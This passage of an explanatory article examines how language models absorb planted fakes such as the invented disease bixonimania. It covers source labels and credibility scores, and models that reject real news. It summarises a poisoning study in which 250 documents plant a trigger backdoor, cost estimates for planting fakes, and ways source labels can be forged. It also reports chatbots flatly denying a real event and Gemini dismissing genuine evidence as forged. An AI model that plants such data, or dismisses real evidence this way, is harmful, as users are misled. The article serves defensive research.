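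In Alber and colleagues' study, 0.001% of the training data was a million tokens (words or pieces of words) out of 100 billion, or about 2,000 articles. Two preprints totaling 10,000 tokens would be a hundredth of that amount. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, and 0.001% of that is 150 million, or 15,000 times as much text as the preprints. Alber and colleagues measured a general rise in harmful statements about medicine and did not test whether a model would learn the name and symptoms of one invented disease.

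The number of documents needed to create the backdoor stayed about the same for models of very different sizes. The largest had 13 billion weights and had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The risk may therefore depend on the number of planted documents rather than their percentage of the training data, and a bigger training set may give less protection than expected.

But the backdoor was about as easy a lesson as a model can learn. Each of the 250 documents contained the same rare phrase followed by gibberish, and the model learned to repeat that pattern. No other text used the phrase differently, and the model did not have to apply the lesson anywhere else. To tell a patient with sore eyes about bixonimania, a model would have to link the disease to symptoms described in new words and choose it over conjunctivitis. Even if belief were as easy to implant as gibberish,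 the backdoor used far more documents than the two on bixonimania.

| False text | What researchers observed |
|---|---|
| One passage, up to ten times (Chang and colleagues) | Small gains in probability, followed by forgetting |
| About 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger phrase |
| About 2,000 articles, or 0.001% of the training text | More harmful medical statements |
| 2,000 to 10,000 documents about one claim (Slocum and colleagues) | Belief in the claim typically begins to appear |

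The last row comes from training under unusually favourable conditions. Half of the documents were about the false claim, and they came at the end of training, so no later text could dilute them. The same number of documents scattered through pretraining would probably have a weaker effect. For the more plausible claims, however, Slocum and colleagues could repeat far fewer distinct documents many times without weakening the effect much.

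They also report that 40,000 documents cost about $80 to generate, or $16 with a cheaper model. Someone trying to put a fake disease into a model's weights could easily afford that. It would be harder to get thousands of pages into a crawl and past a developer's filters and deduplication software. Bixonimania had two preprints and a few blog posts in its first months, which is some way below any of these amounts except the first.

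### Vegetative electron microscopy

The closest thing to a field test of fakes in pretraining was the accidental creation of a nonexistent technique, "vegetative electron microscopy." One likely origin is the scan of a 1950s paper, in which software read across two columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron microscopy" in the other. Another likely origin is a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy," a real technique, because the Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. The phrase later appeared in published papers.

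Researchers at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) tested when language models had picked up the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real — it’s not*, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, produced the phrase, but older models did not. The team examined GPT-3's training data and concluded that the phrase had probably come from Common Crawl, the web archive that Osmanovic Thunström also had in mind when she planted her invented disease.

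This is better evidence about training than the chatbots' early answers about bixonimania, because GPT-3 had no web search of its own. It shows that an error in a few documents can enter a model's weights without anyone intending it. It can't show how many copies were needed, because nobody controlled the number. It is also weak evidence of belief, since a model that writes "vegetative electron microscopy" in a suitable sentence has learned that the words go together but may have learned nothing about what the technique supposedly does.

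The accidental phrase is harder to spot than most hoaxes because it looks almost right. A misinformation filter would have no reason to stop it, and a reader who is not a microscopist could easily miss it. The QUT researchers call such leftovers "digital fossils". They can multiply, because a scientist who uses a model to draft or polish a paper may publish the phrase again, and the next crawl will then collect it from a new and more respectable source.

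Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also produced the phrase. Freethink suggests this is because many companies train on the same crawl. If so, a user who checked the term with a second company's chatbot and got the same answer would have learned almost nothing, because both models would be repeating the same mistake.

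## Training models to weigh claims by their source

A web crawler records the address of every page it collects, but developers usually leave the address out of the training text, so the model receives a biography, a forum joke and a hoax preprint with no label showing where each came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, give the example of web pages about Tim Cook of Apple, which range from a meme ("Tim doesn't cook anymore") to a biography. People read the two differently because they know the source of each, but a model has to infer it from the style. A meme is easy to recognize this way, but a hoax preprint is harder because anybody can imitate the style of a medical abstract.

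Researchers have tried to restore this information in pretraining, in later training, when the model reads retrieved pages, and in the scores used to reward its answers.

### Putting the address back

The simplest remedy is to put a label at the start of each training document. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this on invented biographies. One-eighth of the training text was useful data, in which each fact appeared 100 times. The rest was junk biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. The junk cut the amount of useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of 20. When every useful biography began with the same special token, the reduction was only a factor of two, even though nobody told the model what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li expect a site name such as wikipedia.org to work the same way.

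But the junk in this experiment consisted of rarely repeated facts, not false claims. The model learned which documents contained facts that would come up again, so it would have treated a site that published the same false claim 100 times as useful.

Gao and colleagues tested a method called metadata conditioning, in which each web document began with its site's real address for the first 90% of training. The loss counted only the words of the document. The last 10% used plain documents so that the model would also work without addresses. A model with 1.6 billion weights then averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7 after ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 50% more data to reach the same score. Without the final stage of plain documents, the model scored only 50.3 when tested without addresses.

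One of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The score rose from 35.2 to 38.5, which is mildly encouraging, but the result comes from a single training run, and a planted fake is not a common misconception.

Another result makes it doubtful that the model was learning reputations. When Gao and colleagues replaced every site name with a random string, the average was still 56.7. Apparently the labels only had to show which documents came from the same site. The model may have learned which groups of documents were most useful, or it may just have organised what it learned more neatly, without distinguishing the groups by quality. Gao and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and only the first would help against planted fakes.

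Even then, labeling text with its site's name could make a model more credulous. The bixonimania preprints would have carried the same label as thousands of genuine papers on the same server, and the blog posts the same label as everything else on Medium.

A label can also describe the document instead of the site. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) labelled each page with a program's rating of how educational it was. With ratings in steps of a tenth, models needed 60 billion tokens to reach the level that ordinary training reached after 100 billion, the same speedup that addresses gave. Whole-number ratings had no noticeable effect, and combining addresses with detailed ratings gave no lasting benefit over using either alone. But the program rates only the text, so a well-written hoax would probably get a good rating.

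Labels may also make models worse at handling short prompts, and many questions to chatbots are only one line long. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that models trained with labels were worse at identifying the kind of text from a short passage, but caught up when prompts were longer.

### Learning which labels to trust

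For a label to help against fakes, the model must learn more from a reliable source than from an unreliable one. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed that this can happen without anybody designing the training to produce it. Their experiment, on a model with 2.8 billion weights, went as follows:

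1. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random strings, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz".
2. They wrote definitions linking each string to a name. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings and stood for two sources.
3. In the first stage of training, the model received definitions and, as separate documents, questions with answers. Under the reliable tag, the answers fitted the definition: the tag said that xyz was Cleopatra, and xyz turned out to be a queen. Under the unreliable tag they never fitted: the tag said that abc was Socrates, but abc turned out to have lived in the UK.
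4. In the second stage, the model received only definitions, of new strings, under both tags.
5. The researchers then asked questions about the new strings.

The model answered questions better about people whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. It had predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, and nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating them differently. The first stage had changed how much it learned from each source. The difference in its answers was small but consistent across 20 repetitions.

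A possible explanation is that learning a definition under the reliable tag also helped the model answer questions about the same person. Each training document shifts the model's weights in some direction. After the first stage, these definitions shifted them in a direction closer to the one that training on the questions would have. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this alignment but could not establish its cause.

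This may also help explain why a written disclaimer does little to stop a model from learning a plausible false claim. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the disclaimer was true, but no other training document depended on that. The tags, by contrast, helped predict thousands of answers.

Some of the results are less promising. When the researchers asked the model directly who a string stood for, it did better on definitions under a third tag, which it had never seen before, than on those under the reliable tag. They could not explain this result, which weakens the hope that models will be wary of unknown sources. The effect was also noticeable only in models with at least a billion weights, and the researchers did not test it on ordinary training text.

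A related experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023) used two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of the same chatbots. Other training documents, with no source named, agreed with TechNews 75%, 90% or 100% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. In each version, the model learned to give TechNews's answer.

In both experiments, "reliable" meant in agreement with the rest of the training data. This standard is sensible, and it is the only one available to a model that cannot check claims, but someone who plants enough documents can create that agreement. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could also make a bad source look consistent.

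### Naming the document behind a fact

A model that cannot judge a source could still name it for the user. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) gives every pretraining document a unique identifier. A second stage of training teaches the model to answer questions with a fact and the identifier of the document it came from. Writing these training questions for every document would be impractical, so the second stage covers only some documents. The paper tests whether the model can name the right document for facts from the rest.

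In the bixonimania case, a chatbot that gave the preprint's identifier along with the diagnosis would have let the user open the preprint and find the sentence admitting that it was made up. But an identifier doesn't show whether the source is reliable, and a model could cite a hoax correctly. It is also unclear how the model should cite a fact that came from a thousand documents. If it names one, the user cannot tell whether the other 999 were independent or copies.

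### Credibility scores for retrieved pages

Retrieval makes the problem easier because a document's address is available when the model answers. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) describes credibility-aware generation. Ordinary retrieval gives the model a question and some documents. This method also gives it a credibility level for each document, assigned by a separate assessment, and trains it to take that level into account.

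Another method, CrAM (2025), adjusts a model's attention weights and needs no extra training. These weights control how much each earlier word influences the next word the model writes. In selected parts of the model, CrAM multiplies them by the documents' credibility scores, then rescales them. If two documents each had half the attention and scores of 1 and 0.1, they would end up with about 91% and 9%. This changes the weights directly, whereas a written label may have no effect, but the result depends on how accurate the scores are.

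There is good evidence that models need help weighing claims by their source. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a real news site had given a different number. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in how reliable professional raters judged them to be. When the same claim was attributed to each of two sites, the models moved further towards it for the more reliable site 51% or 52% of the time, barely better than chance. A site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, but neither had much effect. GPT-5, the newest model tested, was the best at moving towards true claims and away from false ones, but it was no better than older models at distinguishing between sources.

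Asking the models to rate each site first helped. Their ratings correlated with the professional ones at 0.41, so they were partly informative. How far the models then changed their answers correlated with their own ratings at 0.46. The models therefore both misjudged sources and failed to act fully on their own ratings, and an external credibility score would fix only the first problem.

*Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) trains models to avoid the second weakness by splitting the task in two. The model first reads only the past answers of other AI agents and summarizes how reliable each agent is. It then receives the current question and the agents' answers to it, so its judgment of those answers cannot affect the summary. The method requires a record of each source's past answers, which a newly invented institute does not have.

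The gains from judging sources can also be tiny. In a preliminary test in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model's score on TruthfulQA rose from 85.03 to 85.19 when it first assessed how trustworthy its documents were. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, where judging sources has little chance to help, so this result does not show how much the step would help with a planted fake.

Developers' rules for their models address how to weigh sources only briefly. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool but should be sceptical of content from unreliable websites. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to treat web pages as information, not as instructions. This rule protects users from commands hidden in a page but not from false claims on it.

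### Forged labels and trusted names

If a model relies on source labels, people have a reason to forge them. Gao and colleagues used made-up labels for a benign purpose. They put invented web addresses such as factquizmaster.com before test questions, and their model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2. Real addresses also affected the results. On a common-sense test, the model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content. The model could not check whether a question came from either site.

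A claim about a source's accuracy is just as easy to forge. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models wrong answers from a source and varied the source's stated accuracy in the prompt. When the stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%, a Gemma model's rate of deferring to the wrong answer rose from 1.3% to 58.6% and a Claude model's rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, while GPT-5.4's changed little. A source that really is right 90% of the time deserves a lot of trust, so Gemma's mistake was to treat the stated accuracy as true.

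Labels that discredit a source may not work properly either. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, both models moved further towards an answer when its source had a stated accuracy of 1% than when it had one of 5%.

Forgers can use a real, trusted name instead of inventing one. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) finds that models that process both images and text have built-in expectations about the credibility of news brands. It warns that people could exploit these expectations to make bad content look respectable or good content look dubious.

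The best defence against forged source labels is for the search software, not the page's author, to assign them. The software has the address of each page it fetches, so it can attach a label that nothing on the page can change. An invented university's website could then no longer label itself as a trustworthy source. This does not help when the fake is on a real site with a good label, which is where Liu and colleagues placed most of their successful fakes, because the label describes the site and not the stranger who posted there.

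Good publishers also make mistakes, as the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* did with bixonimania. A label attached at retrieval can be updated the day a paper is retracted, but updating a pretraining label doesn't change a model already trained on it. This is a strong reason to judge sources when the model answers, even if pretraining labels also help.

A source's credibility also depends on the subject. Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that Drugs.com deserves more trust about drugs than about films, but nobody has ratings for every combination of site and subject. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) gives invented informants a record of accuracy, then varies the subject of their next claim to show how far a model extends trust earned in one field to another.

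Reputation is still useful as long as the model treats it as a starting point. Suppose that only one in 1,000 papers in an excellent journal is a hoax. If a paper there contains the words "this entire paper is made up", the likelihood ratio of 5,000 used earlier for that sentence raises the odds of a hoax to about 5 to 1, so the reader should stop trusting the paper. Bayes' rule combines the journal's record with the paper's contents, and strong evidence of one kind can outweigh the other.

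### When the label decides the verdict

Models do not necessarily combine a source's reliability with other evidence well. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made their tags 95% accurate instead of perfect, the model absorbed false definitions under the reliable tag more strongly than true ones under the unreliable tag, even though the questions in its training data showed which were true.

Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, tested for the same danger in fact-checking models. Each model received a claim and several pieces of evidence, each labeled as high, medium, low or unknown trust. It had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient, state its confidence, and choose whether to search further. The researchers then swapped the high and low labels and repeated the test with the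 same evidence.

When trust fell, the models sensibly became less confident and asked for more evidence in nearly every comparison. But the verdict often changed as well. The swap changed between 4% and 23% of confident verdicts from Qwen3 models, depending on the model and test, and up to half of those from Veri-R1, a model that other researchers had trained to verify claims. One case was about whether mourners kept their distance at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. Changing only a Facebook post's trust level, from low to high, switched the verdict from "supports" to "refutes", with 95% confidence both times.

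Su and colleagues argue that source labels should never affect the verdict, because the model can express doubt about a source through its confidence. This rule works badly for planted fakes. The text of the bixonimania preprints supports the existence of the disease, so a model that followed the rule would still return "supported", only with lower confidence. "Insufficient evidence" is a better verdict when every source is untrustworthy. Most of the verdict changes that Su and colleagues found were to or from "insufficient evidence".

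They accept that a weaker rule is defensible, one that counts only reversals between "supports" and "refutes" as errors. The problem is smaller under that rule, but a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, trained on fact-checking, still reversed about 2% of its confident verdicts in the main test. Most of these reversals happened when the swap lowered every trusted source together, so the model could not have been favouring one source over another.

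Training on right answers alone can make models more dependent on labels. In the main test, it raised the share of changed verdicts for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 10.5% to 15.0%, although trust was not part of the reward. This may be partly because every claim with a low-trust source in the training data was false.

As a remedy, the researchers trained the models on each claim twice, once with the labels swapped, and required the same verdict both times. In the main test, this cut the smaller model's share of changed verdicts from 8.9% to 7.8%, and the model still took labels into account when setting its confidence. The improvement came entirely from fewer changes to or from "insufficient evidence"; reversals were as common as before. The larger model showed no detectable improvement. The training was short, with only 311 claims, so a longer run might do better.

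### Rewarding "I don't know"

A model may describe a fake entity even when it is uncertain that the entity exists, because its training has rewarded confident answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess like students taking an exam that gives no credit for blank answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent tests that mark answers only as right or wrong, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. It adds that the people whose ratings help train models often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

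The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *k* points. A model whose chance of being right is *p* can expect to earn

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

from answering, so answering pays only if *p* is greater than *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). With no penalty, *k* is 0 and even a wild guess is worth making. With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

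Kalai and colleagues want the owners of existing tests to change their scoring. They think adding more hallucination tests would achieve little while well-known rankings still reward guessing.

Training models to weigh claims by their source should help most when a model has no information about a term, for example when a patient's notes mention "serum neurostatin". A cautionary prompt can lead a model to express uncertainty about such terms, and penalizing wrong answers in training might have the same effect without the prompt.

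Penalising wrong answers would do less against a planted page. A model that has read one and is 95% sure that the disease exists will still answer when a wrong answer loses 3 points, because the penalty only discourages answers the model already doubts. The answer key also has to be correct. If it was compiled from published papers and one of them cited bixonimania, the scoring would reward the model for repeating the fake and penalise it for saying that no such disease exists.

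### Telling the user that there is only one source

A chatbot can also tell the user that it found only one source and let them judge the claim. The chatbot can do this without deciding whether the claim is true, but it must notice when several pages have the same origin.

Chatbots often do not weigh claims by their source. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers that had passed an automatic check for correctness. The answers came from Yuanbao, Tencent's AI search tool and one of the tools that cited the Cactus Gravity Protocol articles. Of the 256 answers, 85 (33.2%) cited several pages that did not provide independent support, usually because they traced back to the same origin. Only four openly relied on a single source. Another 32 ignored a conflict between sources. These figures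 cover one company's product, but they show that an answer can pass a correctness check even when its evidence is weak.

The researchers then trained a small model, with 4 billion weights, to grade an answer's evidence in steps. It checks whether the main claim has a relevant citation, whether it has more than one, whether the sources are independent, and whether the answer handles agreement or conflict between them properly. The grade, from 1 to 7, depends on how far the answer gets before it fails a check. The trained model gave exactly the right grade in 83.9% of 1,160 test cases, up from 38.3% before training.

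Next they used the grades as the only reward for training another model to write answers from a fixed set of search results. That model's average grade on 512 questions, as judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro, rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of its answers graded 5 or higher rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. This is the most direct evidence so far that training can improve how a model uses its sources, not just how it responds to labels.

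However, the reward is awkward for planted fakes, because no honest answer can get a grade above 3 if all the support for a claim has one origin. An answer that cites only the original page fails at the second step and gets a 2, while one that also cites two copies of it fails at the third and gets a 3. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first answer earns a reward of 0.17 and the padded one earns 0.33. After training, the number of answers with a grade of 2 fell from 42 to 4, while the number with a grade of 3 rose from 123 to 172. Much of that rise probably came from answers that previously had no valid citation. Still, a developer who wanted answers to disclose when they had found only one source would have to change the reward to give full marks for truthfully saying so.

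The grader is already trained to list the separate origins it finds before giving its verdict, so software could produce such a notice by running the grader on the search results and passing the count to the chatbot. The grader would make mistakes, especially if somebody had paraphrased the copies to hide their common origin. Dates and shared details, such as an institute with no other trace online, would help it identify these copies.

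A notice that a claim has only one source should go to the user as well as the model. Gemini Pro rejected every claim, true or false, after receiving a note that three reports had a single source. A user who reads "I found one source for this, a preprint posted last week" can take the date into account and open the preprint. Such a sentence also does less harm to a real discovery than a flat denial.

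A chatbot should say "I found one source" rather than "only one source exists", because its search may have missed others. Users would soon stop reading this notice if it appeared on every answer, so the chatbot should probably keep it for claims that ought to have several sources or that could hurt somebody if they were false. Claims about bixonimania would meet both conditions.

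## The opposite error: rejecting what is real and new

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. A few hours later, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. "That didn't happen," ChatGPT replied. Perplexity answered that no credible reporting supported the premise of the question, and that any sensational claims the user had seen were probably misinformation. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

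If somebody had made the story up, Perplexity's answer would have been close to ideal. It would earn credit on a test with only fakes, just as Claude did on Makosiewicz's test for denying that Xarumei existed.

*Wired* blamed the training data, which for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes this. When CJR asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so ChatGPT had probably not run a search the first time. Searches cost money and slow down responses, so software selects which questions need one, and companies do not disclose how. A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it fewer resources. If so, flagging the question kept the system from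 finding evidence that the event was real.

The old training data and the lack of a search explain why ChatGPT had no information about the capture, but not why its answer flatly denied that the capture happened. Information that ends in September 2024 is no basis for a claim about what did or didn't happen in January 2026.

Corrections from the user do not always help. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a long argument in which ChatGPT kept rejecting the blogger's statements about Maduro and about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. When the blogger raised the subject again in May, ChatGPT conceded that it had denied Mamdani's position as mayor "too categorically".

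### The wrong year

Gemini 3 rejected the correct date when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used it a day before its release. He told it that the date was 17 November 2025, but its training data ended in 2024 and it insisted that the year was still 2024. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, recounts that Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results. Gemini called them AI-generated fakes and described the "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then realised that he had left its search tool off. Once he turned it on, Gemini confirmed the headlines and apologised.

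Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* gives the same account, but both seem to come from Karpathy's posts, so they count as one source. Users of Google's developer forum provide better support, having described the same behaviour in an earlier model. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, one user reports that the model got the date wrong in Google's tool for developers but right in the consumer app.

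The "dead giveaways" are the most worrying part of Karpathy's account, because the images were genuine. If a model dismisses everything that contradicts it as forged, no evidence from the user can change its answer. A commenter in the forum discussion *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wonders whether this is a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a text to control a model. That is only a guess, but such training does teach a model to distrust what it reads.

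Gemini could have inferred that the year was probably not 2024. Developers release models months after the training data ends, and people then use them for a year or more, so a model should assume that the present is later than anything in its training data. Some models are cautious about the current date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), models with extra training on example answers declined to answer 54% of questions about recurring events, such as which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics, and made up an answer to only 5%.

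### Why a new fact looks like a fake

A supposedly common disease that never appears in a model's training data is probably fake, but one that doctors first described after the training data ended would be missing whether it was real or not. Models that treat the two absences alike will reject new facts along with fakes. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports that models' fact-checking performance declined sharply on claims that dated from after their training.

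When a model can search the web, how strongly a failed search counts against a claim depends on the kind of claim, its date and the language of the search. A president's capture should produce many news reports within hours, so finding none would be strong evidence that it didn't happen. Jung and Gonen warn that searches in languages other than English may find too few pages about real things, which could make a model decline to describe them.

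### Better judgement or just more caution

Suppose a tester asks a model about 100 fake things and 100 real things that are newer than its training data. The model accepts 60 of the fakes and 95 of the real things. When the tester adds a warning that some names may be invented, the model accepts only 20 of the fakes, but also only 55 of the real things. It is right about 135 of the 200 items with or without the warning, so a tester who counted only the fakes would wrongly conclude that the warning had made the model more accurate overall.

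Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to say yes. It assumes that each item gives the model some evidence that the item is real. Real items give more on average, but the amounts vary, and those for real and fake items overlap. The model accepts an item when the evidence exceeds a threshold.

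The ability to tell the two kinds apart is called sensitivity, or *d'* (pronounced "d prime"). It is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. In terms of acceptance, the formula in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) becomes

*d'* = *z*(share of real things accepted) − *z*(share of fakes accepted)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A model that accepts real things and fakes equally often has a *d'* of 0, however cautious it is. The criterion *c* measures the threshold and is the average of the two *z* values with the sign reversed. A positive *c* means the model leans towards rejecting.

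| Illustrative model | Fakes accepted | Real things accepted | Right answers out of 200 | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 60 | 95 | 135 | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| With a warning | 20 | 55 | 135 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| After training to weigh sources | 20 | 90 | 170 | 2.1 | −0.2 |

The warning made the model accept fewer fakes, but it also made the model worse at telling real from fake. If the warning had only raised the threshold and left *d'* at 1.4, the model would have accepted about 71 real things along with the 20 fakes, but it accepted 55.

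The training in the last row would be a real improvement. If a developer lowered that model's threshold until it accepted 95 real things, it would accept about 32 fakes, compared with 60 before the training.

With 100 items of each kind, a drop in *d'* from 1.4 to 1.0 could easily be due to chance. A tester would need roughly 400 of each to be fairly sure the drop was real. The formula for *d'* assumes that the evidence for both kinds follows bell curves of equal width, which may not be true.

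*GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether models can check claims about locations, points out another weakness of raw accuracy. If a model answers "no" to everything, its accuracy depends only on the proportion of false claims in the test.

The best threshold depends on how common fakes are and how much harm each mistake does, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains for people who check AI-written work. Half of the items in the example are fake, but far fewer of the things people ask about are. Suppose users ask the model about 10,000 new things, of which 100 are fake. Without the warning, it accepts 60 fakes and rejects 495 real things. With the warning, it accepts 20 fakes and rejects 4,455 real things. The warning prevents 40 false acceptances but causes 3,960 more false rejections, or 99 for each fake it stops. That might be worthwhile if accepting a fake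 could kill somebody, but not if the item is something harmless like a paperweight.

### Studies that measured both errors

Few studies measure both errors, and hardly any use real things that are newer than the models tested. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a matched comparison. It paired each of 653 real drugs with a fake that had the same ending but a nonsense beginning, such as ampicillin with "dimicillin". The ending is a real clue, because "-cillin" marks a kind of antibiotic. The researchers asked ten models whether each drug was effective for a particular condition, and recorded whether the answer treated it as a real medicine.

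Their detailed results for three small models imply the following rates.

| Model | Fakes treated as real | Real drugs treated as real | *d'* |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 39% | 55% | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 36% | 74% | 1.0 |
| Meditron3, a medical model | 71% | 86% | 0.5 |

OLMo and Qwen did almost equally well on the fakes, but OLMo failed to treat 45% of the real drugs as real, compared with 26% for Qwen. A test of only real drugs would rank the medical model first, even though it accepted most of the fakes.

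Of the 653 real drugs, 37 never appear in OLMo's training data, so they were as new to that model as dimicillin. A larger set of such drugs would be a good measure of false rejection. Mo and colleagues also found that asking models to reason before answering made them accept fewer fakes but reject slightly more real drugs.

In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) gave 57 models 200 invented microbe names, ranging from "Amber Field" to the more convincing "Mycobacterium ferrum". They asked each model how much it knew about each microbe and allowed it to answer "NA". The models claimed some knowledge of the fakes in about a third of all answers. GPT-5-nano did best, claiming knowledge of only 0.5%. But when the researchers gave 22 models the names of 3,884 real species, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4 answered "NA" about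 twice as often as the others.

Not all of those answers were false rejections, because the prompt told models to use "NA" both for species that do not exist and for species they had no information about. A test needs to record these answers separately, since "I don't know this" is honest, while "this doesn't exist" misleads a user about a real species. The "recently discovered" microbes in the study were also not new to the models, as researchers had described them in 2013 and 2017.

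### Warnings and training

Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, measured how a warning affects models' responses to both real and false information. They wrote 196 false notices, such as demands for payment and announcements of changed schedules, and paired each with a genuine notice from the same fictional organisation. Five models with simulated tools rated a notice's credibility and then received a user's request to act on it.

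A short warning cut the share of false notices that Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on from 29% to 7%, but it also cut the share of genuine notices that the model handled correctly from 89% to 48%. These rates imply that *d'* fell from about 1.8 to 1.4, much as in the invented example. *d'* also fell for three of the other models, while the fifth, Qwen3-14B, acted on nearly everything with or without the warning. Any one of these four drops could be due to chance, but the four changes are all in the same direction.

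With the warning, however, all five models' credibility ratings separated false notices from genuine ones better than before. The models apparently judged the notices better but did not act on those judgments. In some cases they had little evidence to act on. A false notice about a changed meeting place may contain nothing that distinguishes it from a genuine one, so a warning could only make the models more cautious about both.

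Training worked better. Kanaan and colleagues trained two small models to refuse 249 false notices and to take the action requested in 249 genuine ones. They then tested the models on real scam messages and false claims from fact-checking archives.

| Model | Acted on real attacks, before and after | Acted correctly on genuine requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.5% → 27.3% | 97.5% → 96.6% |
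| Gemma 2 9B | 86.8% → 15.5% | 97.5% → 83.9% |

By these rates, *d'* rose from about 1.2 to 2.4 for Llama and from 0.8 to 2.0 for Gemma. Training on genuine notices alone made both models act on nearly every attack, so the training data had to include both kinds.

This is the best evidence so far that training can reduce one error without an equal rise in the other. However, the models may have learned to recognise the style of scam messages, which a hoax preprint lacks, rather than to weigh sources. The protection also depended on asking for a credibility rating first. Without that step, the trained Llama acted on 70.9% of attacks, and its results varied greatly from one training run to the next.

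Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested a more specific warning, a briefing they wrote after studying the persuasion tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims. The test used 240 false claims and 40 true ones about events after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended. The briefing helped GPT-4o-mini, but the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were more complicated. On claims it reported knowing nothing about, Gemini initially rated the true ones 0.88 points more believable than the false ones on a seven-point scale. The briefing reduced this gap to 0.44 because Gemini became more doubtful of the true claims but not of the false ones. When the researchers added a reminder that a persuasive style does not make a claim false, the gap grew to 1.96.

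Adding one reminder therefore made a harmful briefing useful. But GPT-4o had written all the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so some of the gain may reflect differences in style. The briefing would probably do little against the bixonimania preprints, which are not written to frighten readers. They mislead mainly by looking like medical research, a feature they share with genuine papers.

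### AI reviewers and surprising papers

A model that reviews scientific papers has to judge claims that are supposed to be new. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) compares reviewers' scores with how disruptive each paper turned out to be. Roughly, a paper is disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the work it built on. Both human and AI reviewers tended to give disruptive papers lower scores. A reviewer may believe a result and still consider it unimportant, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean disbelief, but it can keep a real finding from being published.

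The more common fault in AI reviewers is leniency. In *All Accept, No Reject* (2026), OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 accepted roughly 67% of 137 manuscripts, about the same as human reviewers, while other models accepted more than 98%. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that GPT-5-mini gave weaker papers inflated scores. A reviewer can be too lenient in general and still undervalue the most original work. Making such a reviewer stricter would correct the leniency but lead it to undervalue original work even more.

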